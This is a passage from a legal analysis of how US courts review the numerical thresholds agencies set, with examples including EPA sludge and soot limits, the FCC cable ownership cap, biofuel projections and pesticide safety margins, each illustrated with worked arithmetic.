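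For each of ten metals, the EPA worked out two possible limits for "clean" sludge, which users could spread without further regulation. One came from an estimate of risk, and the other was the concentration that 99% of samples did not exceed in a survey of sludge from about 200 treatment plants. The EPA adopted the lower of the two, which for chromium and selenium was the survey figure.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Leather Indus. of Am., Inc. v. Env't Prot. Agency* (1994), Judge Patricia Wald rejected both survey-based limits. The EPA called them a margin of safety, but she wrote that "a margin of safety must be rooted in an analysis of risk". A percentile only describes the sludge that plants produce, so a 99th-percentile limit could restrict harmless sludge or allow dangerous sludge. A panel of experts had made the same criticism when the EPA proposed the 98th percentile, and the agency could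 not explain why the 99th was any better.

The EPA also argued that the limits would stop sludge from getting worse. Wald replied that this was no reason to freeze current practice unless dirtier sludge would do harm. The percentile depended, too, on which plants the survey happened to include. The highest chromium level in the survey was 3,750 milligrams per kilogram, but the leather industry said, and the EPA did not contest, that plants treating tannery waste produced sludge with more than 30,000.

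The risk-based method was better, but the EPA applied it too broadly. For arsenic, it estimated that a hectare of land could safely hold 41 kilograms. It assumed that people would spread 10 tonnes of sludge on that hectare every year for a century, which gives

41 kg ÷ (10 tonnes × 100 years) = 41 milligrams of arsenic per kilogram of sludge

But users of heat-dried sludge, a common fertilizer, usually spread only 2 or 3 tonnes a year. At 3 tonnes, the same calculation gives about 137 milligrams per kilogram, so the limit was more than three times as strict as the EPA's own estimate of risk required. Similarly, the EPA calculated its risk-based selenium limit for a small child who ate sludge every day for up to five years, then applied it to highway medians. Wald accepted that an agency may use simple rules that do not fit every case. But the EPA already had information about heat-dried sludge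 and low-contact sites, and it gave no adequate reason for ignoring that information.

The EPA set a separate limit on chromium in soil, 3,000 kilograms per hectare, to protect crops. It chose that number because it was the highest amount in its field studies. Those studies had found no danger to corn at any level, and the corn absorbed less chromium where the soil contained more. Wald held that the EPA may err on the side of caution but may not engage in "sheer guesswork".

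The 1997 ozone limit was also at the edge of the data, but it survived judicial review. The EPA had evidence that ozone harmed people at 0.08 ppm and lacked such evidence below that level. For chromium, it had evidence of safety up to 3,000 kilograms and no evidence about larger amounts. Congress had asked for protection against effects that the EPA could reasonably anticipate, and the agency had no usable evidence of any from chromium. A cautious person might still refuse to go beyond the amounts tested, but Congress had not asked for that much caution.

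### The cap that stayed at 30%

In 1992 Congress told the FCC to stop cable television companies from growing so large that they could unfairly keep channels from reaching viewers. The next year the FCC barred any company from serving more than 30% of subscribers. It later changed its calculation twice and arrived at 30% each time.

The FCC capped any one cable company's share of the market so that a new channel could survive even if the largest company refused to carry it. For the version of the cap that reached court in 2001, the FCC estimated that a channel needed access to 40% of the market, which would seem to allow one company to have the other 60%. The FCC halved this to 30% in case the two largest companies both turned the channel down. The D.C. Circuit rejected the cap because there was no evidence that companies would collude, and it told the FCC to take account of competition from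 satellite television.

The FCC then dropped the second company from its reasoning but changed the other figures. It now estimated that a channel needed 19.03 million viewers out of about 96 million subscribers, and that an average channel reached only 27.42% of the customers of the companies that carried it. The share of the market a channel needed was therefore

19.03 ÷ 96 ÷ 0.2742 ≈ 0.72

The FCC put the needed share at 70%, which capped the largest company at 30%. If it had kept its earlier estimate that a channel reached 50% of those customers, the needed share would have been about 40% and the cap about 60%. In *Comcast Corporation v. FCC* (2009), the D.C. Circuit called the new result "somewhat surprising", since cable companies could carry far more channels than before. *Court rejects cap on cable market share* (Yao, 2009) put Comcast's share at 25%, so the cap left it little room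 to grow.

The court struck down the cap because the FCC hadn't adequately accounted for competition from satellite television. Satellite companies had almost doubled their share of subscribers in six years, from 18% to 33%, and a cable company that refused a popular channel might lose customers to them. The FCC counted satellite customers in the 96 million, but its estimate of how many viewers a channel needed used data that ended in 2001. It argued that people were reluctant to switch, although about half of satellite customers had switched from cable. It also said that measuring the competition would be "quite difficult". Ginsburg, writing for the court, accepted that a difficult problem may justify simplifying assumptions, but said it didn't justify leaving out something so obviously relevant.

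The court concluded that the FCC had not shown that a company with more than 30% of subscribers would threaten competition or the variety of programmes. It cancelled the cap outright, partly because the FCC had disregarded the court's 2001 instructions. The line-drawing doctrine, which might have excused choosing 30% over 32%, did not help the FCC because its evidence did not show that the right range included either figure.

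### Whether an agency needs a principle

The EPA's ozone and particle limits survived, and the D.C. Circuit's complaint that the agency had no principle for choosing them failed in *Whitman*. But *Shifting Sands*, a 2004 article by law professors Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant, made a similar criticism. It argued that the EPA presented the limits as the product of science and never stated a principle for deciding how much risk to accept.

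After *Whitman*, business groups argued that the 1997 limits were arbitrary because the EPA had not identified a level of acceptable risk. The D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that the EPA did not have to identify one. The agency must describe the standard it is applying, but may do so in words. Judge Tatel reasoned that if the EPA had to measure every risk before acting, it would have to leave dangerous pollutants alone until it fully understood them. The Clean Air Act requires the opposite, because its margin of safety is meant to protect against risks that are not yet known.

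This settles what the law requires, but the critics are right that the explanations are hard to use. Nobody could work out from the decision on 0.075 how much lung damage the EPA considers acceptable, or predict where it would set the next limit. The EPA might have been unable to adopt a principle such as "no more than one death per 100,000 people", because it did not trust its estimates at low concentrations, but it could have adopted one about evidence, such as setting each limit just below the lowest average at which a sound study had found significant harm. The 1997 limit of 15 µg/m³ roughly followed that rule. If the EPA had committed itself to the rule, it would have had much more trouble keeping 15 in 2006, when its advisers could point to harm in cities with cleaner air. An agency may prefer not to state a principle for this reason.

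### What an explanation must cover

No statute sets out a general list, but the cases suggest that an agency should cover five points when it defends a number.

**The endpoint protected.** The agency must say what harm the number should prevent, and for whom. In 2006 the EPA also had to set a particle limit to protect visibility, but it never decided how far people should be able to see, though its staff had suggested 40 to 60 kilometres. It reused its health limits because 27% of counties would probably fail them, while only 24% would fail one version of the limit that its staff and advisers preferred. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that between 47% and 85% of counties would fail six other versions. More importantly, counting counties does not measure how clear the air would be. Without a target for visibility, the EPA could not show that its limit was adequate. It made the same mistake with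 its 2008 ozone limit for plants, which the court sent back in 2013.

The agency needs to explain why it didn't set the number higher or lower, but the explanation can be short. When farm groups challenged the daily limit of 150 µg/m³ for coarser particles, such as dust, the EPA answered that studies had linked deaths to air that exceeded the limit, but not to air that generally met it. It considered the evidence of illness too uncertain to justify a stricter limit. The court accepted this explanation.

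The agency has to address the main contrary evidence. It may reject a study because it is small, because something else could explain the result, or because it addresses a different question, but it has to apply these objections consistently and consider related studies together. The same goes for its opponents. The farm groups cited studies that found no significant effects from dust storms, but the EPA noted that people may stay indoors during them. The judges said the groups had treated uncertainty about whether the dust was dangerous as certainty that it was safe.

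An agency can often justify rejecting an alternative with one practical reason. The farm groups wanted a separate limit for rural dust, and the EPA replied that it had no reliable way to tell rural and urban mixtures apart. The city of Pueblo, Colorado, wanted exceptions to the sludge limits for particular sites, and the EPA replied that it might have to work out limits for thousands of sites. The courts accepted both replies. Under the Clean Air Act, challengers can raise in court only the objections that somebody raised during the comment period. Environmental groups lost one argument about coarse particles in 2009 because they had not raised it in time.

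**Costs, where the statute allows them.** *Whitman* bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets the air standards, but under other statutes an agency can lose in court for ignoring them. The law in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) told the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider cost, because a rule that does far more harm than good is not appropriate.

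## Defending the model, proxy or forecast behind the number

When a number comes from a model, a proxy or a forecast, US courts look for a rational link between the method and reality. The agency must also disclose its assumptions and be able to respond if observations contradict its predictions. A clear explanation is not enough if the method describes the world badly. The FCC showed all its arithmetic when it defended the 30% cable cap, but it lost because it had left out competition from satellite television.

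*Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) reviewed 30 years of court challenges to the EPA's models. It describes a model as data plus the assumptions or equations that turn the data into a prediction. Judges accept that every model simplifies, and they usually let the agency decide whether a more elaborate one would be worth the cost. Nearly all of the EPA's defeats came after it replied vaguely to specific, well-documented criticism. The agency was especially vulnerable when it used a model outside the conditions it was designed for.

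For example, the EPA listed the industrial chemical MDI as a high-risk air pollutant, using a general model of how gases spread from a factory. Manufacturers showed that MDI is solid even at 37°C, so it would not escape as a gas. The court found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical.

An agency doesn't need much evidence that a model fits. One EPA test simulates what leaks out of waste in a municipal landfill. When mining companies objected that their waste did not go to such landfills, the EPA had no evidence that any of it did, and lost. By the next case, it had inconclusive evidence, partly from eyewitnesses, that a little mining waste had gone to such landfills, and the court found this sufficient. In the same case, the EPA lost over waste from old gas plants because it had no comparable evidence.

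### When the data contradict the forecast

Power plants emit nitrogen oxides, which drift across state lines and help form ozone. In the late 1990s the EPA set limits on these emissions for 2007, based on how much fuel it expected each state's plants to burn that year. The D.C. Circuit (2001) explained in one of two related cases that the EPA took fuel use in 1995 or 1996 and applied a growth factor from a widely used computer model of the electricity industry. But the growth factor came from the model's projections for 2001 to 2010, so the EPA was applying those years' growth rates to a period that started about five years earlier.

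Suppose, with invented figures, that a state's plants burned 100 units of fuel in 1996 and that the model correctly predicts growth of 1% a year from 2001. The EPA's method gives

100 × 1.01^11 ≈ 112 units in 2007

If fuel use grows by 3% a year until 2001, the true figure is

100 × 1.03^5 × 1.01^6 ≈ 123 units

The projection is about 9% too low, although the model made no mistake about the years it covered.

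In *Appalachian Power Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit approved the EPA's model but objected to how the agency had used it. Some states had offered higher projections of their own, but the court accepted that the EPA could reasonably prefer one method for every state. However, the EPA's projections implied that electricity generation in some states would shrink over a decade, and the agency had not explained why anyone should expect that. The power companies also had actual figures showing that plants in Michigan and West Virginia had already burned more fuel in 1998 than the EPA projected for 2007.

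The EPA replied that companies could buy extra emission allowances, but doing so would raise their costs. It said fuel use varies from year to year, which did not explain why use in 2007 would be well below the 1998 level. It also said the errors would probably even out across the region, but it had set the limits state by state. The court sent the growth factors back to the EPA, while accepting that the agency's choice might turn out to be right.

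In 2002 the EPA announced that it would keep its original projections, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The EPA now explained that the modelled and regulated periods largely overlapped, and that adding earlier years would have taken more time and money and forced it to simplify other parts of the model. The agency also produced historical records showing that fuel use had sometimes fallen for several years in a row.

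The judges relied on newer data as well as the EPA's explanation, so the explanation alone might not have been enough. By 2001 fuel use in Michigan had dropped to the level the EPA had projected for that year, 8.7% below its projection for 2007. The EPA may have been lucky with its timing, because 2001 was a recession year.

### A forecast must aim at accuracy

Congress wanted American drivers to use cellulosic biofuel, which is made from sources such as switchgrass and farm waste. In 2007, when nobody produced it commercially, Congress set yearly amounts that refiners and importers would have to buy. Each year the EPA had to determine the "projected volume" of production, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. If the projection was below the amount Congress had set for that year, the EPA had to lower the requirement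 to match.

| Millions of gallons | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's target (in ethanol-equivalent gallons) | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| EIA's projection | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA's projection | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | No figure in the court's opinion |

The oil industry's trade association challenged the EPA's projection for 2012. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Williams (2013) held for the D.C. Circuit that the EPA could depart from the EIA's estimate and could use the biofuel producers' own plans with suitable caution, although the producers had predicted significant output for 2011 and made nothing. But the EPA had said it was balancing uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". Williams ruled that Congress had asked for a prediction of what would actually happen, and that the EPA's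 method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy".

In a footnote, he described the fault more exactly: the EPA had planned for its expected overestimates to exceed its expected underestimates. Imagine a 60% chance that the industry produces nothing next year, a 30% chance that it produces 5 million gallons and a 10% chance that it produces 15 million. A forecast of 3 million gallons is neutral in this sense:

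- Expected overestimate: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 million gallons
- Expected underestimate: (0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 12) = 1.8 million gallons

For a forecast of 8 million, the expected overestimate is 5.7 million and the expected underestimate is 0.7 million. Even the neutral forecast will be too high 60% of the time, so two years of overestimates do not prove bias. The EPA's stated purpose was much stronger evidence of bias.

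Courts do let agencies set standards that industry cannot yet meet. For example, the EPA has required cleaner diesel engines after identifying the main technical steps and giving plausible reasons to think manufacturers would complete them in time. In those cases, the companies that had to meet the standard could develop the technology themselves. With cellulosic biofuel, Williams summarized the EPA's message to the producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers," and those customers, the refiners, could do little to increase production.

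The biofuel producers argued that the lawsuit was too late, because the EPA had first used its method a year earlier and challengers had 60 days to sue. Williams answered that a method of prediction "can look more arbitrary the longer it is applied". Adopting an untested method may be reasonable, but an agency that keeps using it has to consider how well it has worked. The EPA had projected 6.6 million gallons for 2011 and the industry had produced none, which made the EPA's decision to use the same method for 2012 harder to defend.

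The EPA had left the overall target for advanced biofuels unchanged, reasoning that sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could cover a shortfall of 490 million gallons, but it never said how much of each it expected. The court accepted the lack of a numerical forecast because Congress had required one only for cellulosic fuel and the EPA had relevant evidence, including 2.4 billion gallons of domestic biodiesel capacity.

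### Caution that Congress did not request

The EPA tilted its biofuel forecast to help an industry grow. Agencies also tilt estimates to protect people or animals, which may seem more defensible. The National Marine Fisheries Service did this for the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 368 remained, according to a 2022 assessment. Ship strikes and entanglement in fishing gear cause most right whale deaths. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Service had to determine whether the lobster fishery was "not likely" to jeopardize the species.

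From 2010 to 2018, the Service recorded only two whale deaths or serious injuries from gear known to come from the United States. But observers find fewer than half of the carcasses, and the Service could not trace most of the known entanglements to a country. It assigned half of the untraced deaths and half of the unseen ones to US fisheries, and concluded that the lobster fishery and a related crab fishery killed about 46 whales a decade. The Service said it was giving the whales the "benefit of the doubt", and admitted that its population model very likely overestimated the chance of decline.

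Lobstermen sued over the finding and over new restrictions on their gear, which the Service expected to cost them $50 million to $90 million over six years. Ginsburg (2023) ruled for them in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*. He read "likely" to mean more likely than not, and pointed out that the Act requires the best available data rather than the most pessimistic. The Service's only basis for thinking that Congress required its approach was half a sentence in a 1979 congressional report. The Service also asked for deference under *Baltimore Gas*, but Ginsburg treated the use of worst-case assumptions as a question of law.

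Cautious assumptions can also add up to more caution than anyone intended. Suppose a model multiplies three independent quantities, and for each the agency picks a value with only a 10% chance of being too low. The chance that all three are too low is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

An agency might defend each choice separately and still end up with a result that it does not believe.

Ginsburg called the estimate of 46 deaths a "staggering departure" from the two on record. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two are only the deaths that somebody documented and traced. Ginsburg did not hold that 46 was wrong. Assigning half of the unknown deaths to the United States might have been reasonable, but he could not tell what the Service would have chosen without its presumption in favour of whales.

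*Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, objects that the ruling prevents the Service from using predictive models to assess the danger to a species. This seems too strong, because Ginsburg expected the Service to reach scientifically defensible predictions in most cases and said that courts would defer to them.

Ginsburg is more open to criticism for saying that the Service must disregard an effect when no reasoned prediction is possible, because treating an unknown harm as zero is not neutral either. He based this requirement on the Service's own regulations, which covered only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur", so it may not apply to agencies with different rules.

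### Caution that Congress did request

In 1996 Congress told the EPA to apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children when it limits pesticide residues in food. The EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that the margin will be safe for infants and children. Suppose animals tolerate 30 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight. The EPA already divided such figures by 10 in case people are more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.3 milligrams. The extra margin for children lowers that to 0.03. If the EPA uses an extra margin of 3 instead of 10, the result is 0.1.

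For seven pesticides, the EPA reduced the extra factor to 3 or dropped it. Environmental groups sued in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They argued that the EPA had no reliable data because it had estimated pesticide levels in drinking water with computer models instead of measuring them.

In *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), Judges Pregerson and Ikuta agreed that a model's results can be reliable data. Nobody can sample the whole country's water, and the EPA had based its models on sites where pesticides were especially likely to reach water. Outside scientists had reviewed the models, and the EPA had compared the models' predictions with measurements. The judges also agreed that the EPA did not have to wait for studies it had requested from manufacturers on how three of the pesticides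 affected developing nervous systems.

The judges disagreed about the new factors for those three pesticides. Pregerson, writing for the majority, said the EPA had not explained why it chose 3 for two of them and 1 for the other, "as opposed to 4x or 5x or 8x or 9x". The EPA had reported no sign that the young were more sensitive, but it had not connected that finding to a particular factor. The court sent the limits back to the EPA.

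Ikuta dissented because the environmental groups had never raised this objection with the EPA. She also thought the EPA's reasoning was clear enough. In one case, it had dropped the factor because the pesticide behaved the same way in water as another it had already assessed. In another, it had kept a factor of 3 because a study was still missing. A factor of 3 is a common choice in toxicology, as a halfway step between 1 and 10 (the square root of 10 is about 3.2).

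Courts do not normally ask an agency why it chose 3 over 4, as the line-drawing cases show. Here, though, Congress had already set the number at 10 in the statute, so the EPA had to show that its replacement would also protect children.

### The rule for cautious estimates

Taken together, the cases support a rule that an agency must estimate neutrally unless Congress told it to be cautious. If Congress did, caution is the starting point, and the agency needs evidence to relax it. Ginsburg stated part of this rule when he wrote that if Congress wants precaution, "it says so", and he gave the example of the Clean Air Act's requirement of an adequate margin of safety.

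| Words in the statute | Starting point | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| "Projected volume" of biofuel | Neutral | Tilted the forecast upwards, and lost |
| "Not likely to jeopardize" a species | Neutral | Used worst-case assumptions, and lost |
| "Adequate margin of safety" for air | Cautious | Set an ozone limit of 0.08 ppm without proof of a safe level, and won |
| "Additional tenfold margin of safety" for children | Cautious, with a number | Reduced the margin for three pesticides without enough explanation, and lost |

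Some statutes favour the industry instead. McGarity and Wagner discuss a much-criticized case about the Consumer Product Safety Commission's ban on an insulation foam that gave off formaldehyde. The commission estimated that living for nine years in a home with the foam would cause between 0 and 51 extra cancers per million people. An appeals court overturned the ban, partly because the estimate was too imprecise. The commission's statute required it to weigh benefits against costs and support its decision with substantial evidence, so uncertainty counted against the ban.

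The benzene case complicates the rule, because Justice Stevens let OSHA make cautious assumptions even though it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Ginsburg did not discuss that case, but the two decisions are probably consistent. OSHA's job was to set standards that protect workers, while the Fisheries Service was acting as a scientific adviser, and Ginsburg stressed that such an adviser should not choose "whales over people". An agency with power to set a limit may therefore be allowed to be more cautious, particularly if it publishes its best estimate first and then explains any margin it adds.

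### Several factors instead of one cutoff

An agency can sometimes avoid relying on a single figure. After a court upheld the annual limit of 15 µg/m³ for fine particles, the EPA had to list the areas that exceeded it or that "contribute" to excess pollution nearby. It presumed that every county in a metropolitan area that exceeded the limit contributed. It then used nine factors, including emissions, traffic, population and weather, to decide whether to adjust the boundaries, and left them unchanged in only 7 of 39 areas.

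In *Catawba County, North Carolina v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), states, counties and companies complained that the EPA had never said how much pollution counts as contributing. The D.C. Circuit held that the EPA did not need a numerical cutoff and could weigh all the circumstances if it defined and explained its criteria, which it had done in hundreds of pages.

One of the EPA's tools was a score for each county's emissions. If a county emitted 50 of its metropolitan area's 100 tons of carbon particles, and carbon made up 40% of the area's locally produced pollution, the county scored

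0.5 × 40 = 20 points for carbon

The EPA added up the points for each type of pollutant. But it had assumed that carbon made up 21% of the particles from large power plants, when the true share for plants burning bituminous coal was 2.9%. If all of the county's carbon in this example came from such a plant, the county emitted about 7 tons, and its carbon score should be about 5. A rule that listed every county with more than 10 points for carbon would have listed this county by mistake.

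The error did not invalidate the EPA's list, because the score was only one of several tools for assessing one of the nine factors. The EPA had recalculated the scores for the 23 counties that the industry named and explained why it would still have listed them. For example, Jefferson County, Indiana, scored lower than before but still higher than its neighbours, because its power plant emitted so much sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide.

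The nine factors also made it hard to prove that the EPA had been inconsistent. New York pointed out that the EPA had listed Westchester County, at 12.5 µg/m³, but not Hardin County, Kentucky, where the air was dirtier, at 14.1. The EPA could answer that Westchester had more people, more emissions and over 100,000 commuters into New York City.

Rockland County, also in New York, had a better argument because one part of the EPA had used a cutoff. The agency's New England office ranked counties by score, counted down from the top until it had covered 80% of an area's emissions, and generally cleared the rest. Rockland was outside New England, but its score of 1.9 would have cleared it under the same test. The EPA had also treated the county's commuting figures inconsistently. Rockland was the only one of the 225 counties and parts of counties on the list that the court sent back.

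A test with several factors is therefore easier to defend than a cutoff, but its outcome is harder to predict. It also doesn't help when Congress has asked for a number, as it did for cellulosic biofuel. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on deference to agencies' readings of statutes, which *Loper Bright* has since ended. A court might still conclude that Congress chose a word as loose as "contribute" to leave the method to the EPA.

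## Changing a threshold, leaving it alone, and what happens when it fails

In 2020 the EPA reviewed its annual limit for fine particles, or soot, and left it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). In 2024, after a change of president, it lowered the limit to 9. In 2025, after another change of president, it asked a court to cancel the new limit. US law lets an agency change its position this often, but the agency has to follow a lawful procedure and give reasons each time.

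### The test for a change

The basic rule for changing a policy comes from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC had generally tolerated a single expletive in a live broadcast. It then decided that even one could be indecent, and applied the new policy to two music awards shows. An appeals court wanted the FCC to justify abandoning its old policy. Justice Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, held that an agency need not convince judges that its new policy is better than the old one. The agency must acknowledge the change, stay within the statute, and have good reasons for the new policy.

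The agency must give a more detailed explanation when the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. Suppose an agency lowers an exposure limit from 10 ppm to 5. If it has simply decided to tolerate less risk, an ordinary explanation is enough. If it previously found that 5 ppm was no safer than 10, it must explain what it has learned since. If factories have just bought equipment designed for 10 ppm, it should also address their reliance on the old limit, unless the statute bars it from considering cost.

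In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an FCC decision despite weak data. The FCC had relaxed or dropped several limits on media ownership, including the eight-voices rule from *Sinclair*, and predicted that the changes would do little harm to ownership by women and minorities. It acknowledged the gaps in its data and asked the public for better evidence, but received none showing harm. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the APA places no general duty on agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. Opponents of a new number therefore take a risk if they criticize the agency's data without supplying their own.

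An agency can also change what it demands without changing any published number. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA had done this. The agency had suggested in guidance that they might not need long-term studies, but then rejected their applications for lack of strong scientific evidence. The Supreme Court first considered whether the FDA had changed its position. Justice Alito, writing for a unanimous court, found that the guidance had been vague and that the FDA had never promised in it to accept weaker evidence.

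The FDA had also told applicants that their marketing plans would matter, then rejected their applications without considering the plans. It argued that this mistake made no difference to the outcome, and the justices sent that question back to the appeals court. So a company that relies on guidance about how to meet a threshold is much better protected if the guidance is specific.

### From 12 micrograms to 9

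In 2020 the EPA's scientific advisers disagreed about whether to lower the soot limit. The agency's head, the Administrator, looked at the average pollution level in each of the main US studies that used air monitors. The mean of those averages was 13.5 µg/m³. He kept the existing limit of 12 µg/m³ because it was below that mean.

His successor used the lowest average instead of the mean. In 2024 he chose 9 µg/m³ because a newer study had linked soot to harm where the long-term average was only 9.3. The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld this choice in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* in June 2026. It accepted three reasons for the change: new studies, the advisers' unanimous view that 12 was too high, and a reassessment of the older evidence. The advisers' unanimity might be less impressive because most of them were new, but one of the two who had served on both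 panels had switched from supporting 12 to supporting a lower limit.

Industry groups argued that the EPA's own reasoning pointed to 10. The agency had said that a limit up to 15% to 18% above a study's average would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For the lowest study, this gives

9.3 × 1.15 ≈ 10.7 µg/m³ and 9.3 × 1.18 ≈ 11.0 µg/m³

The EPA replied that it also wanted to protect people in the most polluted parts of each area. The court found this permissible, although it said that 9 was not the only number the evidence could support.

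The challengers also said the EPA had ignored businesses that relied on the old limit. The judges gave this argument little attention because Congress had expressly allowed the EPA to revise the limit at any time. Under such a statute, a company can hardly claim to have relied on the limit staying the same.

### When an agency leaves an old number alone

A group that thinks a threshold is out of date has a much better chance in court if Congress requires the agency to review it. The Clean Air Act requires a "thorough review" of each air standard every five years. The *Kentucky* opinion describes this as a way to stop standards from falling too far behind the science. Groups can challenge a decision to keep the number after such a review as they would any other rule, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the 15 µg/m³ limit in 2009 in response to such a challenge. Several groups also sued over the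 2020 decision to keep the limit at 12 µg/m³, but the court has kept that case on hold for more than five years at the EPA's request.

When no review is required, the group usually has to start by petitioning the agency. The APA lets any interested person ask an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and the agency must briefly explain a refusal. Courts review refusals very leniently because an agency with limited staff has to choose which problems to work on. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court called this review "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The EPA still lost because its reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, such as foreign policy, had nothing to do with the statute's test.

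New evidence can also undermine an agency's refusal to change a threshold. The Department of Agriculture allowed trainers to put chains on show horses' legs if the chains were below a certain weight. A later study found that chains light enough to be legal injured the horses, but the department declined to revisit its rule and gave almost no explanation. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ordered it to reconsider. The study mattered because it contradicted the factual basis of the limit. A petitioner who merely thinks the agency should be more cautious would have a far weaker case.

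If an agency neither acts nor refuses to act, suing it is fairly simple when Congress set a deadline that the agency missed. After the EPA lowered the soot limit to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, it had until February 7, 2026 to designate which areas met the limit and which didn't. A state with an area over the limit then has to plan how to clean it up. California and other governments sued under a provision that lets anyone, after giving notice, ask a judge to enforce a mandatory duty. State of California's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in June, alleges that the EPA had still not designated any areas.

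The EPA did not dispute that it had missed the deadline. It asked for another year and a half, as Guillén (2026) reported in *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*. In July the judge ordered it to finish by February 6, 2027, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026). The plaintiffs won easily, but the court's deadline was still a year later than the legal one.

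If there is no deadline, the challenger must show that the delay is unreasonable. Courts use a loose test from *TRAC v. FCC* (1984). They consider how long the agency has taken, whether people's health is at stake, and what other work the agency would have to put off.

Environmental groups used this test against the EPA's standard for lead dust on floors, which was 40 micrograms per square foot. They petitioned for a stricter one in 2009, and the EPA agreed to start work but had proposed nothing eight years later. In *A Community Voice v. EPA* (2017), the Ninth Circuit ordered the agency to propose a rule within 90 days and finish a year after that, but let it choose the number. The EPA lowered the standard to 10 micrograms in 2019.

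The D.C. Circuit is due to decide whether the EPA has broken the Clean Air Act by declining for 25 years to set standards for every type of incinerator, according to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*.

### What happens to a number that fails

When a court finds a threshold unlawful, it can cancel it (vacatur) or send it back to the agency while leaving it in force (remand without vacatur). The D.C. Circuit chooses between them with a two-part test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). Congress had told the Commission to recover nearly all its costs from its licensees. The Commission exempted colleges from the fees, partly because they could not pass them on to customers. It refused relief to a uranium processor that said it couldn't pass them on either, and did not properly explain why it treated the two differently.

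The judges first asked how serious the fault was, and in particular whether the Commission might be able to justify the same decision with better reasons. They thought it might. They then asked how much disruption vacating the rule would cause, given that the Commission might later restore it. The Commission would have had to refund fees that it could probably never collect again, so the judges left the rule in place.

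A threshold with a gap in its explanation is therefore more likely to stay in force than one the agency had no power to set. The test also helps explain why courts are reluctant to cancel a pollution limit for being too weak, since cancelling it could leave people with even less protection while the agency worked on a new one.

When a court vacates a rule, the earlier law normally returns. If a court vacated the 9 µg/m³ soot limit, the old limit of 12 would return. Some chemicals in drinking water have no older federal limit to return to. In 2024 the EPA set the first federal drinking water limits for PFAS, a family of extremely durable industrial chemicals. It limited two of them, PFOA and PFOS, to 4 parts per trillion (ppt) each. Its health goal for both was zero, but the Safe Drinking Water Act requires the limit to be only as close to the goal as is feasible, and 4 ppt was the lowest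 level that laboratories could reliably measure.

Suppose a court found fault with the PFOA limit before the deadline for meeting it. The effect on a water supplier would depend on how much PFOA was in its water and whether it had already acted:

| Court order | 6 ppt, no filters yet | 6 ppt originally, filters installed | 3 ppt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacatur | Need not install filters under federal law | Has spent money on a duty that no longer exists | Loses any federal duty to test for PFOA |
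| Remand without vacatur | Must prepare for the deadline, though the limit may change | Is ready if the limit survives | Must keep testing, and might need filters if the EPA chose a lower limit |
| Stay | Can wait, but may have to hurry if the limit survives | Can save money by running the filters less | Can pause testing |

The same orders affect competition between regulated companies. A factory that cut its emissions early is worse off than a slower competitor if a court cancels the rule, and better off if the rule survives.

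The stay in the last row is a temporary order that suspends a rule while the case continues. A judge considers who is likely to win, whether the challenger would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how one would affect others and the public. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court stayed the EPA's ozone plan for 23 states. Other courts had already blocked the EPA from applying the plan in 12 of them, and the agency had not adequately explained why its emission limits still made sense for the rest.

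The D.C. Circuit then let the EPA explain further. States objected that the agency could not add new information after the comment period, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Urges Justices to Deny Challenge to 'Good Neighbor' Remand* (2024). Their objection has some merit, because an agency given a remand to explain its decision better can use it to invent reasons.

Vacatur usually protects everyone the rule covers, including companies that never sued. Some judges doubt that the APA allows this, and the Supreme Court expressly left the question open in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), when it restricted nationwide injunctions.

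### When the agency stops defending its number

An agency that dislikes a number it inherited can replace it through notice and comment, but this takes time and the new number needs reasons that satisfy *Fox*. In the soot case, the Trump administration looked for a quicker way. The EPA had defended the 9 µg/m³ limit at oral argument in December 2024, then had the case put on hold and said it would write a new rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the limit, saying that it "now confesses error", as E&E News reported in *EPA to scrap lifesaving soot pollution limit*.

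The EPA now agreed with the industry groups that it should have done a thorough review before changing the limit outside the five-year cycle. It also said it should have considered costs, although *Whitman* had ruled that out in 2001. States and health groups that had joined the case on the EPA's side continued to defend the limit without the agency.

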